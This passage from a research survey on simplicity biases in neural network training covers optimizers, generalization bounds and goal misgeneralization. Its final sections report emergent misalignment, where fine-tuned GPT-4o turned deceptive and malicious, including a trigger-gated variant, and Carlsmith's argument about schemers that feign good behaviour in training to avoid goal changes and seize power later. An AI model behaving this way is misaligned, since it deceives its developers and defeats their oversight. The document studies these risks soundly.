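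The volume hypothesis concerns the relative sizes of regions that fit the data, so a tiny probability does not refute it. The paper therefore compared two image networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of which had an extra loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but this "poisoned" network generalized worse and ended in a smaller region, as the hypothesis predicts. Its region had been the larger one for much of training and became smaller only around step 30,000, when the losses on the validation images and on the separate set also moved far apart. This shows an association between volume and generalization, but not that the probability of training ending in a region is proportional to its volume.

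The paper rejects the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples weights exactly as Bayesian inference would. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 10 in another. Bayesian sampling would spread the weights about 3 times as widely in the flatter direction. Gradient flow shrinks the spread exponentially, so after one unit of time the weights are spread about 8,100 times as widely in that direction. The paper considers a weaker version more plausible, in which training chooses between whole regions in proportion to their volume but does not follow the Bayesian distribution within each region.

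### Changing the optimizer

If the architecture determined everything, different optimizers would find similar solutions. The same paper suggests why they may not. SGD treats every weight equally, so it benefits from the large volume that simple functions occupy. Adam rescales the step for each weight, which may partly undo this advantage. That could explain why Adam often trains faster than SGD but generalizes worse, though the paper does not test this hypothesis. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with Adam relied on the easy feature, as did those trained with SGD.

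Muon, a newer optimizer, changes the order of learning more clearly. It treats each layer's update as a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to about 1, so weak directions move as fast as strong ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies a simplified version on two-layer linear networks. Each factor of a component grows at a constant rate, so the component grows like $t^2$ and reaches size $s$ after a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. A component of size 4 therefore takes twice as long to learn as one of size 1, whereas under gradient descent from a small start it takes about a quarter as long as one of size 1.

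Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. The SGD-trained network relied on the digit for much longer, while the Muon-trained one began to use the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more. When they made the pixel brighter, the result reversed, and Muon gave better accuracy on images without the pixel. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps only if that feature is the one the network should use. Earlier papers had claimed that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse than Adam or Muon when the data contain a shortcut.

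Another of their experiments kept the architecture and training data fixed. A linear network had to map four numbers to four output vectors, with seven different input encodings and seven output channels. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings of encoding and channel. SGD and the simplified Muon fitted these perfectly. SGD also got the other 35 right, because its shared hidden layer learned one common rule of approximately rank 4. The simplified Muon memorized the training pairings and failed on the new ones. The volume of each solution does not depend on the optimizer, so volume alone cannot explain this difference.

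Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar failure in a two-layer transformer, which extrapolated to related but unseen data when trained with SGD but not when trained with Muon. They note that the large language model DeepSeek-V4 had already been trained with Muon, but they tested only small networks on artificial tasks.

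## Whether these biases predict what large trained models will do

Most proofs of these biases assume that training fits every example perfectly, uses plain gradient descent, starts from small random weights and applies no weight decay. Training a large language model usually violates all four assumptions. Several results from 2025 and 2026 each relax one, but none covers a standard transformer.

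| Assumption | Large-model training | Recent results that relax it | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit | The same context can precede different words, so no model predicts every token | Zhang, Saxe and Latham | Stages of learning before the network fits the data, with partly heuristic arguments |
| Plain gradient descent | Adam or Muon, with small batches | Baek and colleagues; Dragutinović and colleagues | Linear classifiers with Adam; two-layer linear networks with a simplified Muon |
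| Small random start | Fine-tuning starts from a trained model | Min and Vidal; Cai and colleagues | Matrix factorization with every entry known; nearly homogeneous networks once the loss is low |
| No weight decay | Engineers commonly use it | None of these | |

Each result keeps most of the other assumptions. For example, Baek and colleagues still assume that a linear classifier can separate the data. Older work on representation cost covers weight decay, but it describes the best possible weights, which training may not find.

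Weight decay changes which solution training reaches, even in linear regression. For the equation $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, gradient descent from $(3, 0)$ ends at $(3.4, 0.8)$, the nearest perfect fit. If we add the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ with $\lambda = 0.01$, gradient flow halves the part of the weights perpendicular to $(1, 2)$ about every 69 units of time, because the data loss has no gradient in that direction. Training then ends at $(0.998, 1.996)$ from any starting point. The theorem that training finds the nearest fit therefore no longer holds with weight decay if training runs long enough. How much a large model's starting weights still matter depends on the decay rate and the length of training.

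Rudoler and colleagues' gradient-matching method doesn't require a proof, so researchers could use it to test these theories in larger networks. But it can only estimate the effect of something that engineers could leave out of training, such as dropout, which makes it hard to apply to a transformer's design as a whole.

### Simple classes and simple functions

Even a proof that didn't need these four assumptions would show only that training prefers some solution, not that the solution works on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues divide the usual explanation of why networks generalize into three steps: training prefers some perfect fits to others, the preferred fits are simple, and simple functions do well on new data. They know of no theorem that supports the last step, since the classical theorems concern whole classes of functions, as the first section explained.

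For example, suppose a learner chooses from 1,000 functions fixed before seeing the data. A function that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs fits 200 random examples with probability at most $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,500. The chance that any of the 1,000 functions is that bad and still fits is therefore at most 3.5%. The only property of the class this bound uses is its size, so it holds equally for 1,000 tables of random outputs and 1,000 short formulas. A short description also doesn't guarantee a simple class. The functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter, yet for any number of suitably chosen points, their signs can match any labels.

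The classical guarantees don't cover networks that fit noisy data perfectly. Under those guarantees, the gap between training and test error shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. But if 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best classifier disagrees with 10% of new labels, so a network that fits its training labels perfectly has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it sees. Researchers have turned instead to properties of the single function that training finds, such as a low norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the word "simplicity" makes this look like an application of Occam's razor, the traditional advice to prefer simpler explanations, when it is an assumption about which functions are good.

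They consider several ways to defend the assumption. One is to suppose that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as such a general claim. Another is to suppose that datasets contain simple patterns, partly because of how people collect and label them. A more modest approach is to give up on a general principle and study the structure of the data in each field, such as the statistics of natural images.

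### Simple data and soft preferences

Two papers that predate this argument contain possible answers to it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are simple and that networks are biased towards simplicity too. They began with a theorem that every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible yes-or-no labellings. This average weights every labelling equally, and almost no labelling has a short description. Each labelling is a string of bits, and at most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

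To show that real labels are compressible, Goldblum and colleagues encoded them as a compressed trained network plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. This encoding was far shorter than a plain list of the labels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried. They also trained a small convolutional network on tables converted to images, with one pixel per column. It performed well even though neighbouring pixels had no spatial relationship.

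They then measured how strongly GPT-3, a large language model, favours simple number sequences, using sequences generated by formulas. For example, the formula $(2 + i) \times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the complexity of the simplest formula for it. The version with 175 billion weights favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did. Untrained copies of GPT-2 also favoured simple sequences.

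These results are good evidence that networks are well suited to real data. They explain less about why, because the evidence that labels are compressible comes largely from networks that had already learned them. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly argue that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that this simplicity then cannot explain the success without independent evidence for it.

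Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a learner can generalize well with only a soft preference for simpler functions, without any restriction on which functions it can choose. In one example, a degree-15 polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher-degree terms did at least as well as unpenalized polynomials of degree 2 and 15, on three different problems and at every training-set size he tried. He also argues that larger networks prefer simple functions more strongly because flat solutions fill a larger share of their weight space. This is a version of the volume hypothesis, for which the evidence is mixed.

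Wilson relies on a bound that applies to individual functions. Before seeing the data, choose a probability $P(h)$ for every function $h$ in a countable set. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of $n$ examples, every $h$ satisfies

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

If $P(h)$ halves with each extra bit in the function's description, a function that fits 50,000 examples perfectly and takes 1,000 bits to describe has an error of at most 8.3%, with 95% confidence. The limit rises to 26% at 10,000 bits and 83% at 100,000. Wilson cites a 2022 result in which this kind of bound gave a maximum error of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

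The bound holds for any $P$ chosen in advance, so it is not the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing. If $P$ gave one bizarre function a probability of ½, and that function happened to fit all 50,000 examples, the bound on its error would be 0.6%, much tighter than for the 1,000-bit function. The bound therefore favours simple functions only if $P$ does. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that such bounds still depend on the assumption that functions with a high $P$ will fit the data. Wilson agrees that any $P$ is allowed and that a poor choice makes the bound loose, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a good match between networks and data counts as an explanation.

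The bound also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover the changed conditions under which a model that learned a shortcut feature fails.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied such failures in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour.

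When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It could still avoid obstacles, but it no longer did what the reward was meant to teach. They call this goal misgeneralization and found it in three other games.

| Game | During training | During testing | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right end | Coin anywhere | Went to the right end |
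| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward at a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The behaviour was consistent across random seeds, but more varied training reduced it. Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level could collect coins throughout the level.

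Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals that were easier than the intended one, perhaps because those goals used simpler features or brought rewards more often, but they gave no measure of simplicity that could have identified the goal beforehand. They inferred "go right" from what the agent did, then ran further tests to rule out "go to the wall". The preference for the yellow gem agrees with earlier evidence that colour is easier for networks than shape, but they did not derive the 89% figure from a theory.

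Marty and colleagues' method could be used for a stronger test. Researchers could measure how much experience an agent needs to learn each goal separately, predict which goal it will pursue when both earn the same reward, and only then train it on both.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

The effects of fine-tuning a language model can be harder to guess from the data than the unwanted goal in CoinRun, which was easy to spot in the training levels. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, with no warning to the user about the flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans.

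Betley and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 10 random seeds and ran three comparisons with 6 seeds each. They trained the comparison models on secure code, on insecure code requested for an educational purpose, or on data that made them comply with harmful requests. None of these models showed the same broad misalignment. The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger, and the misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

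*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in eight areas other than code, including health, law and car maintenance. These datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes 2025 experiments that found the effect in three families of open models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In these experiments, a single rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of one column and one row to a weight matrix, was enough to cause it.

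Rank doesn't explain why the effect spreads to other subjects. A rank-1 change is as simple as a matrix change can be by that measure, but the researchers imposed that limit, and a change that affected only code might also have rank 1.

The educational comparison is hard to explain by the simplicity of the code alone, because adding a harmless reason for the insecure code prevented the effect. An explanation has to include what the model learned before fine-tuning. If pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, as Marty and colleagues suggest, then pretraining on human text might make "act maliciously" easier to learn than "write insecure code but otherwise behave normally". A harmless reason for the code would then remove the evidence for malice.

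This account is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known. Betley and colleagues had no measure that predicted the effect, and they list predicting it as an open question. Some later evidence fits the account. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) looked for fine-tuning changes that avoid broad misalignment by adding a loss based on KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. If training needs an extra loss to keep the change narrow, it probably produces the broad change by default.

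### Counting the goals that fit

Some researchers use similar reasoning to ask whether advanced models would deceive their developers. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers "schemers", models that would behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In his counting argument, power helps with almost any long-term goal, so a capable model with such a goal could have a reason to earn high reward in training to keep its developers from changing the goal. Many goals could therefore produce a schemer, while relatively few would make a model behave well for the intended reasons. So if we know nothing else about which goals training favours, we should take the possibility of schemers seriously.

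Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance that using standard methods to train sufficiently advanced, goal-directed models would produce schemers.

According to the simplicity argument, training may also favour simple goals. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, so training could produce one with a very simple goal, whereas the intended goal may be complicated. Carlsmith doubted that this advantage would be large, because a capable model already represents the concepts that its goals refer to. A schemer would also need extra reasoning to work out how to behave during training.

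Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They pointed out that the functions that fit a training set but fail on new data greatly outnumber those that succeed, so the same way of counting would predict that large networks nearly always overfit, which they do not. Belrose and Pope also reject assigning equal probabilities to possibilities out of ignorance, since the result depends on how someone divides them up. Finally, they object to treating a goal as a separate part of a model that training fills with one option from a long list. In their view, a goal is a way of summarizing behaviour, so there is no separate set of hidden goals to count.

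The experiments on random weights support their objection to counting functions, because some functions turned up far more often than others. Counting weight settings instead avoids this problem but still leaves out any preference that gradient descent adds. A counting argument in this form would need an estimate of how much of the weight space schemers occupy, and neither side provides one.

The simplicity argument also requires a way to compare how simple different goals are. Degree, frequency and rank apply to functions or matrices, and none of them can be used to determine whether "gain power later" is simpler than "help the user".

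CoinRun gives some support to both sides. Reward alone did not determine the agent's goal, which is the starting point of Carlsmith's argument. But agents with different random seeds behaved the same way, which suggests that training strongly favored one goal rather than selecting at random from many possible ones. The experiment offers little evidence about scheming, because going right requires no plan to mislead anyone.

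### Forecasts made before training

There appears to be no published case in which researchers measured a simplicity bias, used it to forecast how a large model would behave in new conditions, and then checked the forecast. Marty and colleagues checked their predictions, but only for small networks that classified handwritten digits. They kept the networks and images small because estimating a feature's complexity took so much computation, and doing the same for a large language model would take far more.

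Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to predicting the behavior of language models, though without a measure of simplicity. They found that the models' internal activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards. They also tried to reach different solutions by changing the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task. No strong run was better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss, so the broad effect was probably not specific to one schedule.

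If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, researchers might be able to predict which unrelated answers will change most by computing the neural tangent kernel between new questions and the training examples beforehand. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found moderate to high overlap between the changes in activations on training and evaluation prompts, which is consistent with this idea. But they measured the overlap after fine-tuning, so their result does not test a prediction.
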